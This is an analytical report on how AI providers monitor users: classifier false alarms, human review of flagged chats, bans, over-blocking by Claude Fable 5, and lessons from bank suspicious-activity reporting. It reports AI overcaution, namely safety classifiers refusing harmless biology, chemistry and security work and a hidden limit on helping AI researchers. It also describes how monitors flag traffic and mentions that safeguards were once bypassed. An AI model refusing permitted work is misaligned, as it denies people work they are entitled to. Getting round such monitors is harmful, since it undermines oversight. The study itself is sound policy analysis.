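To limit the loss of privacy, OpenAI's *How to incorporate a safety identifier* tells developers to "hash" each user's username or email address, which converts it into a string that does not reveal the original. OpenAI can then group a person's requests without learning their name. However, anyone who already has an email address and knows the hashing method can hash it and look for a match, and users may also name themselves in their prompts.

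### When people read the conversations

Human reviewers read the flagged passage and often the text around it. They can correct a classifier's mistakes, for example by recognising that an alarming passage comes from a novel. This review may let a wrongly flagged customer keep their account, but it requires a stranger to read part of a private conversation.

Anthropic has published fairly detailed limits on this access for organisations that lost ZDR under its 30-day rule:

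- By default, its staff cannot read retained conversations. They can open one only through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag.
- Only a small group of approved reviewers can do this.
- A tamper-proof log records every access, and reviewers cannot alter it.
- Anthropic deletes the conversations automatically after 30 days, unless its systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them.

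Anthropic gives a flag as an example of a reason for access, so there may be other reasons. Its policy also sets no maximum period for keeping flagged conversations, the ones a wrongly suspected customer would most want deleted.

An outsider cannot verify any of these limits by using Claude. The model's replies look the same whether or not anyone reads the conversation, and customers cannot inspect Anthropic's storage to check that a record has been deleted. Eligible organisations can obtain audit logs of access and manage their own encryption keys, but they still have to trust that the logs are complete. Individual users have neither option. Anthropic says it regularly tests its wider security programme, but customers would learn more from an independent audit of who had opened conversations and why.

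Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, the contract that covers designated models from other companies, makes similar promises. Google stores logs of prompts and outputs outside the customer's account, and authorised staff may review them when necessary on a "need-to-know basis". Google says the logs are covered by Access Transparency, a service that shows customers when its staff access their data. But customers' own encryption keys do not cover the logs, so a customer cannot block Google's access by withdrawing a key.

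Reviewers may work for another company. OpenAI's *Sub-processor list*, which names its contractors, describes an outside platform that, for some moderation work, receives content only after it has been flagged. The platform keeps samples during the review. Sending only flagged content limits how much the contractor sees, but the customer has to trust a second organisation to delete the content.

### Warnings, bans and appeals

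After a review, OpenAI may warn a user, limit or end their access, or stop them from sharing particular content. It considers the severity of the violation, previous violations and legal requirements. It says it "may" tell the user its reasons, but does not promise to.

Some accounts face stricter checks without losing access. A user who thinks a block is mistaken can give the answer a thumbs-down, but OpenAI says this does not immediately remove the checks. If the checks keep blocking harmless requests, the user can send OpenAI's support team the exact message, the time and a redacted description of the task. People doing confidential work may therefore have to reveal something about it to show that it is harmless.

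Business customers of cloud companies often get a chance to respond before they lose access. Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring* says that customers using OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud receive an email and can typically explain or correct the problem, except in severe or repeated cases. Google may also ask for clarification before it acts.

According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, Claude users may receive warnings, but a banned user has to log in and appeal after the ban. People banned from personal plans for violating the usage policy can still delete their account and export their data. Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation, which matters to someone who has kept months of work in Claude.

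Providers also close accounts by mistake for reasons unrelated to classifiers. In the OpenAI forum thread *Account Deactivated*, rvarella complained that OpenAI was rejecting appeals without explanation after a bug had closed accounts. A reply, apparently from OpenAI's staff, confirmed that a "known issue" had wrongly deactivated some accounts and invited anyone still locked out to contact support. The thread does not show how many people the bug affected.

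### What the companies publish

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million Anthropic reported for the previous six months. Two earlier Anthropic reports, *Platform Security* (2025) and *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), gave even lower totals.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned bans as a share of appeals |
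|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

The share of successful appeals roughly tripled in early 2026. Anthropic may have banned more people by mistake or reviewed appeals more generously. It overturned at least 42,000 bans on appeal in six months.

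The figures are not enough to determine how often Anthropic bans the wrong person. Only about 3% of banned users appealed in early 2026. Someone running thousands of fake accounts has little reason to appeal, and an innocent user may switch to another chatbot instead. The total number of banned users is also not a count of dangerous users, because it includes people who opened accounts from unsupported countries or broke other terms.

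Anthropic does not break the bans down by reason. It also does not publish how many conversations its classifiers flagged, how many its staff read, or how many warnings it sent, so readers cannot work out how many people had their conversations read by staff for each ban. *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives one related figure, a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic, but it covers only one system and does not separate correct refusals from mistakes.

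Anthropic breaks down its reports of child sexual abuse material by how the material was detected. Of the 15,079 reports it sent to the US clearing house for such cases in early 2026, 12,614 came from matching files against known images and 2,018 from a classifier meant to detect new ones. A similar breakdown of bans is possible, and would show how many began with a search of stored conversations.

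OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives totals for government data requests and child-safety reports, but no worldwide total for bans or appeals. The company does report its actions against users in the European Union, as EU law requires. The 2025 figures cover ChatGPT and several other services, but not the API. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company counts warnings and suspensions in the same category, so readers cannot tell from that category how many people lost access.

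## How false alarms grow when misuse is rare

Even an accurate classifier will mostly flag innocent people if the misuse it looks for is rare enough. The reasoning needs four terms:

- The base rate, p, is the share of accounts that really involve misuse.
- The detection rate, s, is the share of misusers' accounts that the classifier flags.
- The false positive rate, f, is the share of harmless accounts that it flags.
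- The false alert share is the share of flagged accounts that turn out to be harmless.

The false positive rate is easy to confuse with the false alert share. A company can truthfully say that its classifier flags only 0.1% of harmless accounts, even if 99% of the accounts it flags are harmless.

### The chance that a flag is right

Suppose a provider has N accounts. Misusers hold pN of them, and the classifier flags psN of those. Harmless users hold the other (1 − p)N, and the classifier flags (1 − p)fN of those by mistake. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags gives the chance that a flagged account belongs to a real misuser. N cancels out:

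ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) applies the same reasoning to mass surveillance and calls the problem the "base-rate trap".

The figures in this example are hypothetical. A provider has 100 million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to serious misusers. Its classifier flags 90% of the misusers' accounts and 0.1% of all other accounts. A second review then keeps 95% of the correct flags and 1% of the false ones.

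| | Misusers | Harmless accounts | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 1,000 | 99,999,000 | – |
| Flagged by the classifier | 900 | about 100,000 | 0.9% |
| Confirmed by the second review | 855 | about 1,000 | 46% |

Even if the classifier caught all 1,000 misusers, the share of its flags that are correct would rise only from 0.9% to 1%, because false flags would still outnumber correct ones a hundred to one. The base rate of misuse affects that share much more. If one account in 100 belonged to a misuser, 90% of the same classifier's flags would be correct. A provider can therefore be fairly reliable at flagging something common, such as spam accounts, and still be wrong about nearly everyone it flags for building a weapon.

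The second review makes the flags far more reliable, but it reduces users' privacy. If people review the flags, they must examine about 100,900 accounts, or 118 for each misuser they confirm. Reading one conversation per account, at five minutes each, would take about 8,400 hours. The provider could instead have a second model review the accounts and show staff only the 1,855 it also flags. Staff would then read far fewer innocent people's conversations, but would miss the 45 misusers the second model wrongly cleared.

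### When both stages make the same mistakes

The example probably overstates the accuracy of the second review. The harmless accounts that a classifier flags are those that resemble misuse, such as a toxicologist's or a thriller writer's, and these may mislead the second reviewer too. If the reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of them instead of 1%, about 20,000 innocent users are confirmed along with the 855 misusers, and only 4% of the confirmed flags are correct.

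*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tests software meant to detect when an attacker has taken control of an AI agent. One detector, set to catch about 80% of attacks, flagged 12% of ordinary harmless runs but 39% of harmless runs that resembled attacks. When attacks made up 2% of all runs, the detector raised about 12 false alerts for every true one. At 0.1%, the paper calculates, only 0.4% of its alerts would be correct. These results come from a research collection of agent runs, not from a provider's customers, but they show how much a detector's reliability depends on the harmless cases in the test.

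A provider can reduce shared mistakes by giving each stage different evidence. In Anthropic's newer system, a probe of the model's internal computations passes suspicious exchanges to a separate classifier that reads their text. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the probe agreed less closely with a text classifier than two text classifiers did with each other. But the researchers measured this on attempted jailbreaks, so it is better evidence that the two stages miss different attacks than that they wrongly flag different people.

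### Error rates on ordinary traffic

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of Anthropic's original weapons classifiers on 5,000 conversations from free and paying Claude users. The classifiers, which targeted chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. In a separate automated test without real users, the model refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts with the classifiers and 14% without them.

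Anthropic measured the successor system's 0.05% refusal rate in December 2025 by running the new classifiers in the background on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, so around 110 exchanges received a closer automated check for each one flagged for refusal. The fall from 0.38% to 0.05% exaggerates the benefit of the new design, because the paper's own version of the older design refused only 0.073%.

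Each rate limits how many refusals can have been correct, although neither separates mistakes from correct refusals. Suppose one query in 100,000 is a real attempt at weapons work. A million queries would include 10 real attempts, while a system with a 0.05% refusal rate would refuse 500 queries. Even if it caught all 10 attempts, 490 of its refusals, or 98%, would be wrong.

A low false-alarm rate per query can also add up for a frequent user. If every query carried the same 0.05% risk, someone who sent 1,000 harmless queries a year would have a 39% chance of at least one refusal. The actual risk is uneven because most people will probably never ask anything that resembles weapons work, while a biologist may do so every day.

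### Claude Fable 5 and its wider net

Refusals became much more common when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Its classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation. Anthropic said, based on early data from real use, that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. When they did, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. The 5% figure is not directly comparable with the 0.05%, because a session can contain many queries and the new classifiers covered far more topics.

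Many of these interruptions were deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. After Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards, Anthropic trained another classifier that blocked their technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

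*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small outside test from June, used 120 multiple-choice exam questions and no real users. Fable 5 wrongly blocked 43 of the questions, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
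| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

One blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes. Fifteen questions per subject are too few to estimate precise rates, but chance does not easily explain why every high-school biology question was blocked.

Professional evaluators found similar problems. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, and the refusal rate was about 35% on another test of long agent tasks. The cybersecurity result differs sharply from the exam result, perhaps because Vals AI's questions called for practical work rather than textbook knowledge. These benchmarks contain more advanced science and security work than most people's conversations, so they reflect specialists' experience better than the average user's.

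Anthropic has since narrowed the classifiers. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), it acknowledged that it had launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. An August update cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in its testing. The update mainly helped people with everyday questions, such as what a lab result means. The 85% is a relative figure, so it does not show how many harmless questions the classifier still stops.

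Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports a test on real cybersecurity traffic. Anthropic sampled sessions from two older models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5, but more than Claude Opus 5. The result depends on the language model's selections, and it could make some of the same mistakes as the classifier it was helping to assess.

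Finding false alarms itself reduces privacy, because a person or a model has to examine real conversations. Anthropic says it keeps Fable 5 traffic for 30 days partly to identify and reduce false alarms. Customers who want fewer of them may therefore have to accept more data retention.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model refuses fewer harmless requests than its predecessors. The tests used difficult conversations representative of real traffic, but OpenAI ran them without the classifiers and other safeguards that surround the model in use. OpenAI warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic", so they don't show how often ChatGPT blocks harmless requests.

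### Whose work gets interrupted

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI warned users in *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, that extra safety checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work. The affected work could include tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity and tasks that an agent had been running for a long time. Some of the checks monitor for an AI agent exceeding its instructions, so they can stop a task even when nobody suspects the user. In ChatGPT or OpenAI's coding tool Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task run through the API stops.

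Security researchers are especially likely to have legitimate work blocked. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI acknowledged its limits on Astra would also prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses to fix weaknesses. Published error rates may leave out much of this blocked work. Anthropic counts a block on debugging or patching as a false positive, but it deliberately blocked authorised test attacks and bug bounties on Fable 5 because it could not yet tell which users had permission. Under its definition, blocking a professional tester whose contract allows the attack does not count as a false positive, even though it stops legitimate work.

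After the August update, Fable 5 still passed questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, and Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research. Anthropic said it was being cautious because developing a live vaccine requires growing the germ that the vaccine protects against, so a vaccine maker and an attacker may need similar help.

Anthropic limited the help Fable 5 gave AI researchers with developing leading language models, and at first did not show users when it was doing so. It later apologised and told Fortune (2026) that it would make the safeguard visible. Hidden blocks are particularly hard to correct because a user who thinks the model is performing badly has no reason to report an error.

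The rates above don't cover people who write about violence. OpenAI tests Astra on conversations in which no single message reveals a violent intention but the whole conversation might. One of its safeguards also combines warning signs across conversations. A crime novelist who spends weeks plotting a fictional murder could produce similar signs.

Sometimes the user didn't write the suspicious text. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* says that Claude Opus 5's cybersecurity checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and material from connected tools. An accountant who asks for a summary of an email could trigger them if the email contains malicious code.

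On the product page for *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic directs teams to its verification programmes if their legitimate work suffers. False alarms therefore increase the demand for identity checks. A harmless user who would not otherwise send Anthropic a passport may do so because a classifier keeps wrongly flagging their work.

### How certain a provider should be before it acts

Whether a false alert share of 99% is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. When a provider acts on a flag, it prevents harm B if the user is a real misuser and does harm C if the user is innocent. If q is the chance that the flag is right, acting does more good than harm when qB > (1 − q)C, which is the same as q > C / (B + C).

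Suppose that stopping one real weapons request prevents 1,000 times as much harm as one wrongful refusal causes. Blocking flagged requests is then worthwhile if more than about 0.1% of flags are correct. In the first stage of the worked example, 0.9% are correct, which is well above this threshold.

A wrongful ban does more damage, because the user may lose months of work and a tool they need for their job. If a correct ban prevents 10 times as much harm as a wrongful one causes, banning does more good than harm only if more than 9% of flags are right. The first stage doesn't meet that threshold. After the second review, 46% of flags are right, which is enough, but the figure drops to 4% if both stages make the same mistakes.

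A report to the police can lead to an investigation, which the provider cannot undo by restoring an account. If a wrongful report does as much harm as a correct one prevents, more than half of the flags must be correct to justify reporting, and even the 46% in the example is too low. A credible threat to kill someone within hours would require less certainty, because B, the harm a correct report prevents, would be far larger. These ratios are illustrative, but they show why a provider should not use the same threshold for every consequence.

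A provider also cannot reach the certainty it wants just by tightening its criteria. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* examines systems that flag a person only after finding a certain number of suspicious traits. Requiring more traits quickly reduces false positives, but beyond some point the system misses more and more of its real targets.

A person in a chat window can rephrase a refused question in seconds, but a business may lose a day's work if an automated job stops overnight. Customers with zero data retention (ZDR) face additional interruptions. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that the company can block their individual requests, sometimes partway through an answer.

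According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can refuse a wider range of requests from users OpenAI has flagged as potentially high-risk. OpenAI has also expanded its monitoring of these users to include more context. These measures do less harm than a ban, so OpenAI can justify them on weaker evidence. But a user flagged by mistake will face more refusals and closer monitoring, which gives the system more chances to flag them again.

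## What bank reporting rules catch and what they cost

US banks have filed suspicious activity reports (SARs) since 1996, so they have much more experience than AI companies in deciding when suspicion justifies a report. Their record also shows how such monitoring burdens honest customers.

### From an account to a seizure

When a café opens an account at an American bank, the bank verifies who owns the café and asks what sort of payments to expect. From then on, software compares each transaction with general rules and with the café's usual pattern. The bank must file a currency transaction report (CTR) when a customer deposits more than $10,000 in cash. Four deposits of $9,500 in a week might trigger an alert for "structuring", which means splitting up cash to stay below the reporting threshold.

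An analyst reviews the alert. If the café has just catered a street festival, the analyst may close it. If nothing explains the deposits, the bank opens a case, searches its records and perhaps questions the customer. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Second in a Two-Part Series on the Utility of BSA Filings* describes a complaint that official estimates of the burden on banks leave out much of this work. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) cites an official estimate that completing a SAR takes between half an hour and three hours.

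If the bank still suspects a crime, it sends a SAR to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. FinCEN adds the report to a database that 464 law enforcement, regulatory and national security agencies can search. A detective who finds the café's SAR has a lead, but will usually need more evidence, such as subpoenaed bank records, before a prosecutor can bring charges or ask a court to seize the money.

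FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) for the year, or about 13,000 a day, up from 4.3 million in 2022. Banks and other businesses also filed 21.5 million currency transaction reports (CTRs), which require no suspicion.

### How many alerts lead to anything

The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large US banks, surveyed 19 of its members in 2018. Its paper *Getting to Effectiveness* gives their 2017 figures.

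| Stage | Result at the surveyed banks |
|---|---|
| Alerts reviewed | About 16 million |
| SARs filed | More than 640,000 |
| SARs that led to an inquiry from law enforcement | A median of 4%, at banks that record this |
| CTRs that led to an inquiry | An average of 0.44%, at banks that record this |

The banks filed about one SAR for every 25 alerts. If law enforcement had followed up 4% of SARs at every bank, it would have made about one inquiry for every 625 alerts. This estimate is rough because 4% is a median and some banks did not record inquiries. The banks employed more than 14,000 people on this work and spent about $2.4 billion, or $3,750 per SAR, although the money also paid for identity checks and CTRs. The survey isn't a neutral audit, because the institute wants lighter rules and relied on its members' own figures.

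People often claim that 90% to 95% of bank alerts are false. Sayari, which sells software that it says reduces the problem, gives this range in its *Alert Adjudication AMLA Intelligence Brief* (2026) as the "false positive rates" of traditional tools that match names. The range is actually the share of alerts that are false. A false positive rate of 95% would mean that the software flagged 19 of every 20 harmless cases, which no bank could tolerate.

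The Bank Policy Institute's totals imply a similar share for alerts in general, with about 96% not producing a SAR. The figure is approximate because several alerts can lead to one SAR. Treating it as a false-alarm rate also assumes that every alert a bank closed was false, though some of those customers may have been laundering money, and that every SAR was correct, though many concern innocent people. The survey cannot confirm Sayari's narrower claim about name matching.

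EY (2018) interviewed banks in Europe and neighbouring regions and found that the share of alerts leading to suspicious activity reports (SARs) had not improved since 2014.

Many of the reports that banks file seem to be of little immediate use. The National Law Review describes a 2017 study by the British think tank RUSI, which interviewed past and present heads of the national agencies that receive these reports. They consistently estimated that 80% to 90% of reports had "no operational value to active law enforcement investigations". These officials were well placed to judge, but they gave impressions rather than a count, and some of the reports might still help in later investigations.

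### Why a report can matter later

The 4% figure understates how often investigators use SARs, because banks don't know that a report was useful unless an investigator contacts them. An investigator can read the report in the database and learn the name of a suspect's business partner without ever speaking to the bank.

Authorised users searched the database more than 63.9 million times in fiscal year 2025. About 61.4 million of these came from federal agencies that have built the data into their own systems. Some may have been automatic, so the total is weak evidence of how often anyone learned something useful.

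A better measure comes from *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO surveyed a sample of 5,257 investigators, analysts and prosecutors at six federal agencies. More than 72% of these agencies' staff had used bank reports to investigate crimes between 2015 and 2018. They most often found the reports useful for identifying new suspects or expanding existing investigations.

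The criminal investigation branch of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, reported even heavier use in 2025. It searched the data in 94% of its cases, and the main suspect had appeared in at least one report in 88.6% of the cases it opened. But only 11.7% of its investigations began with a report. At the FBI, reports were linked to 38.8% of active investigations in the complex financial crime programme and 15.1% in the international terrorism programme.

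These IRS figures suggest that bank reports help with many investigations but start relatively few. Anthony (2026) argues in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* that this undermines the case for mass reporting. If police mostly use the reports after they already suspect someone, Anthony writes, they could get a warrant for that person's records instead.

Anthony's headline needs a correction because it compares reports of every kind with only the roughly 275 IRS investigations that began with a SAR. About 308 began with any bank report, based on applying FinCEN's 11.7% to an estimated 2,631 investigations in the year. The 275 figure relies on the same estimate, and both counts leave out every other agency. Even so, a few hundred investigations is a small number beside 4.8 million SARs.

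Supporters of reporting can reply that a warrant is useful only if investigators know which bank to ask. Another FinCEN programme partly meets this need by letting investigators ask thousands of financial institutions whether they hold accounts for a named suspect. In 2025 it handled 1,065 requests about 6,883 suspects, and institutions reported 64,259 matches. These searches affect far fewer innocent customers than mass reporting does, but they cannot uncover people who are not yet suspected.

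It is unclear how many crimes investigators solve using the reports. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) found that the US had no comprehensive, government-wide data on the results of its investigations into illicit finance. GAO recommended that the Justice Department develop a way to collect this data. A group of federal task forces was building a database for this purpose, but the Justice Department closed the group in 2025.

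FinCEN also surveys users of its database. About 1,400 responded in 2025, and 90% of them said the data helped them identify new leads. But people who find the database useful may be more likely to answer, and FinCEN warns that low response rates may make the results less useful. GAO found response rates of 2% to 10% in FinCEN's earlier surveys.

### How much criminal money the rules stop

In *Anti-money laundering*, Pol (2020) concludes that the rules affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances. According to the calculation quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), authorities intercept about $3 billion of the estimated $3 trillion that criminals make each year. Compliance costs businesses more than $300 billion, over 100 times the amount recovered.

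The $3 trillion is the weakest number in this calculation. *Can the AML system be evaluated without better data?* argues that there is no credible estimate of how much money criminals launder, worldwide or in any one country. Pol also acknowledges that the data are "poorly validated" and that the findings cannot be definitive.

However, a smaller total would not make the result much more encouraging. Takáts cites a 2001 FBI estimate that criminals laundered $600 billion to $1.5 trillion a year. Pol's $3 billion would be 0.2% to 0.5% of that. According to Public Accountant's *How effective is AML regulation at reducing money laundering?*, Europol, the EU's police agency, estimates that authorities confiscate about 2% of criminal proceeds. That figure includes money that police find without help from banks.

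A more serious objection is that Pol's calculation counts only recovered money, while the rules may also deter crime by making dirty money harder to use. Takáts reports that professional launderers charge criminals 5% to 15% of the money they handle. Applied to the FBI's range, those rates give fees of $30 billion to $225 billion a year, at least ten times the amount authorities recover. Nobody knows how much of this is due to bank reporting, since launderers would charge something anyway for the risk of ordinary police work. But if the rules account for even a fairly small part of the fees, they may cost criminals more than seizures do.

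Pol's calculation is therefore good evidence that authorities recover very little. But we can't tell from the available data how much crime there would be without the rules, so the calculation is weak evidence that the rules achieve very little.

### How fines can make reports useless

Takáts offers an explanation for why banks might file so many reports that investigators don't need. The paper models one bank, one transaction and a government, and Takáts published a later version in *The Journal of Law, Economics, and Organization* in 2011. The title refers to the boy who cried wolf so often that the villagers stopped listening. In the model:

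1. The transaction has a small chance of being money laundering.
2. The bank can pay to examine it. If it does, it sees a signal that looks either suspicious or innocent, but the signal is sometimes wrong.
3. The bank decides whether to file a report, which also costs money. A short report cannot convey everything the bank knows, so the government learns only whether the bank reported the transaction.
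4. The government decides how hard to investigate. The more likely laundering seems, the more effort it makes.
5. If the government proves laundering and the bank did not report it, the bank pays a fine. It pays nothing for reporting an innocent customer.

Suppose the signal looks innocent. The bank can save the cost of a report, c, by staying silent. But there is still a small chance, b, that the transaction is laundering, and a chance, i, that the government investigates it without a report. If the fine is F, the bank's expected fine for staying silent is b × i × F. It therefore reports even a transaction that looks innocent when:

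F > c / (b × i)

This hypothetical example uses Takáts's equations. One transaction in 100 is laundering, the signal is right 90% of the time, examining a transaction costs the bank $10, and a report costs $100. The chance of laundering is 8.3% after a suspicious signal and 0.11% after an innocent one. When the bank reports only suspicious signals, the government has a 50% chance of uncovering the truth about a reported transaction and a 0.67% chance for an unreported one.

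| Fine for a missed case | What the bank does | Share of laundering prosecuted |
|---|---|---|
| None | Does not examine transactions | 6% |
| About $340,000 to $13 million | Reports only suspicious signals | 45% |
| More than about $13 million | Reports everything | 6% |

When fines are very high, the bank reports every transaction, so the reports no longer help the government identify suspicious ones. The government has to spread its effort across all transactions and catches no more launderers than it would without reports. This is worse for society than having no fines, because the bank still pays to examine and report each transaction.

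Takáts concludes that fines should fall when laundering becomes more harmful. The government then investigates more on its own, which already makes it riskier for a bank not to report. If lawmakers also raise fines, they may push banks into reporting everything. Takáts recommends lower fines, or a fee for each report to make banks more selective. The government could return the fees to the banking industry as a whole so that they would not add to its total costs.

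US data up to 2004 fit the model. Reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then fell, while estimates of laundering stayed fairly stable. This evidence is only suggestive, because prosecutors' priorities may have changed for other reasons, especially after the September 11, 2001 attacks.

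FinCEN's fines for failing to report came to $35 million in 2004. In fiscal year 2025, it imposed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties on a bank, a casino and a cash transport company, though these were for a wider range of violations.

Banks face pressure from examiners as well as from fines. Greg Baer complained at a Senate hearing (*Testimony of Greg Baer*) that examiners know nothing about a bank's successes in helping the police, and instead judge it by its procedures and by things they can count, such as alerts and SARs. A bank that sent fewer but better reports might therefore look worse.

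Studies from Italy disagree about whether closer supervision makes reports worse. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, compared banks before and after inspections and found that inspected banks filed more reports, not just more low-quality ones. Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?*, conclude that Italian banks probably sent more false reports after a 2009 reform, while missing fewer real cases. They inferred the decrease in missed cases from their own model, without a direct count.

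Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues also cite earlier research which found that over-reporting fell and the quality of reports improved in the Netherlands after a similar reform. A duty to report therefore carries a risk of over-reporting but doesn't always cause it.

### What honest customers bear

US law forbids a bank from telling customers that it has filed a SAR about them, because a launderer who knew about the report could move the money. But an honest café owner who doesn't know that the bank has reported the deposits cannot explain the festival to investigators. The law also protects banks from being sued over SARs, so a wrongly reported customer has little power to make banks more careful. Takáts mentions that even Bob Dole, a former Senate majority leader and presidential candidate, was falsely reported for money laundering.

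A bank may also close the account. Since it must not reveal a SAR, it may give no reason, so the customer cannot tell whether the cause was a suspicious payment, a clerical mistake or a commercial decision. The customer then has to find another bank without knowing what to correct.

Banks can file large numbers of suspicious activity reports (SARs) without suspecting anyone, as the cannabis trade shows. Many US states had legalised the trade while federal law still banned it, so banks filed SARs even on licensed shops. According to The Marijuana Herald's *FinCEN Releases Latest Cannabis Banking Data, Raising Questions Over Reporting Rules* (2025), about 80% of these SARs recorded only that a marijuana business was involved. Another 13% recorded that the bank had dropped a customer.

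De-risking means dropping whole groups of customers because checking them costs more than they bring in. A bank might earn a few hundred dollars a year from a small remittance firm, which sends migrants' money to their families abroad. If reviewing the firm's many small payments costs thousands, the bank has a financial reason to close the account even if every payment is legal, and the risk of a large fine adds to it. A charity working near a war zone has a similar problem because it sends money to places where armed groups operate, as does a recent migrant who lacks the documents a bank prefers.

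GAO found that the banks it examined had limited higher-risk activities to manage their costs. The 19 banks in the Bank Policy Institute's survey had about 2.36 million customers labeled "high risk." At the median bank, SARs covered about 6% of these customers, and law enforcement followed up on 0.3%. This suggests that the banks had no reason to report most of the customers they gave extra scrutiny.

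When a remittance firm loses its bank account, some of its customers may instead send money home through informal networks such as hawala, in which brokers in different countries settle debts with one another. Takáts notes that these networks usually leave no proper paper trail. De-risking can therefore harm honest migrants and make suspicious payments harder to trace.

Compliance costs small banks more relative to their size. GAO examined 11 banks and credit unions and found that compliance took about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest, but less than 1% at each of the three largest. Identity checks were the most expensive item, averaging 29% of compliance costs, followed by reporting at 28%. The sample is too small to represent all banks, but it suggests that a similar duty could be hard on small AI companies.

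National and worldwide cost estimates are much less reliable. Anthony cites $59 billion a year for US financial institutions, nearly 25 times what the 19 large banks said they spent. Some of the gap comes from the hundreds of thousands of other institutions, and the two figures may count different costs.

Stricter rules also affect trade and investment. *No Country for Dirty Money?* (Fracassi, Lee and Roukny, 2025) estimates these effects using the staggered timing of international reviews. When countries strengthened their rules, trade between pairs of countries fell by 4% on average, though by much less where both had similar rules. Foreign direct investment rose by 8%, so stricter rules may hinder some honest businesses while helping others.

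Reporting also reduces customers' privacy. The House Judiciary Committee's staff report *Financial Surveillance in the United States* (2024) warns that financial records can reveal a person's religion, opinions and interests, and that federal agencies often obtain them without legal process. A SAR filed on an honest customer adds that person's dealings to a database that hundreds of agencies can search, even if no investigator ever finds the report useful.

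### Reforms in 2025 and 2026

US regulators have begun to discourage some unnecessary reports. In October 2025, FinCEN and the federal banking regulators told banks that they need not file a SAR merely because a transaction is close to the $10,000 threshold for cash reports, or document every decision not to file. This makes it easier for banks not to file, much as Takáts recommended, although they may remain cautious while fines are so high.

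FinCEN has also relaxed other duties, and in March 2025 it exempted US companies from reporting their owners to the government. According to Sidley's *Evolving AML/CFT Expectations and Enforcement Priorities* (2026), FinCEN estimates the savings from its deregulation at $10 billion, but that estimate does not show whether investigators lost useful information.

Banks have long wanted to raise the amounts that trigger a report. GAO's 2020 study found that doubling the thresholds would have cut currency transaction reports (CTRs) by 65% in 2018 but suspicious activity reports (SARs) by only 21%. The change would spare many ordinary cash users from government reports, but law enforcement agencies feared losing useful leads.

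The European Union's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority in Frankfurt started work in July 2025, and under a law adopted in 2024, a common set of rules is due to apply across the EU from July 2027. Common rules could reduce duplicate checks for banks that work in several countries, but they could also spread a badly designed duty across the EU.

### How well the comparison fits AI

An AI provider usually has more direct evidence than a bank, which can only guess why the café made its deposits. A classifier can use what people write to separate some cases that would look identical in a payment record, but reviewing its mistakes means reading what people wrote, which is more intrusive than reading a list of deposits.

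The provider can also refuse a request before it does any harm. Banks can block some payments, but a SAR often reaches the government after the money has moved. Another FinCEN programme, which helps fraud victims recover stolen money, shows the value of acting quickly. Its partners froze about half of the $362.6 million that victims reported to it in 2025. The low yield of SARs is therefore poor evidence against classifiers that block dangerous answers immediately. It is more relevant to AI companies' stored conversations and reports to the police, which depend on somebody using the information well later.

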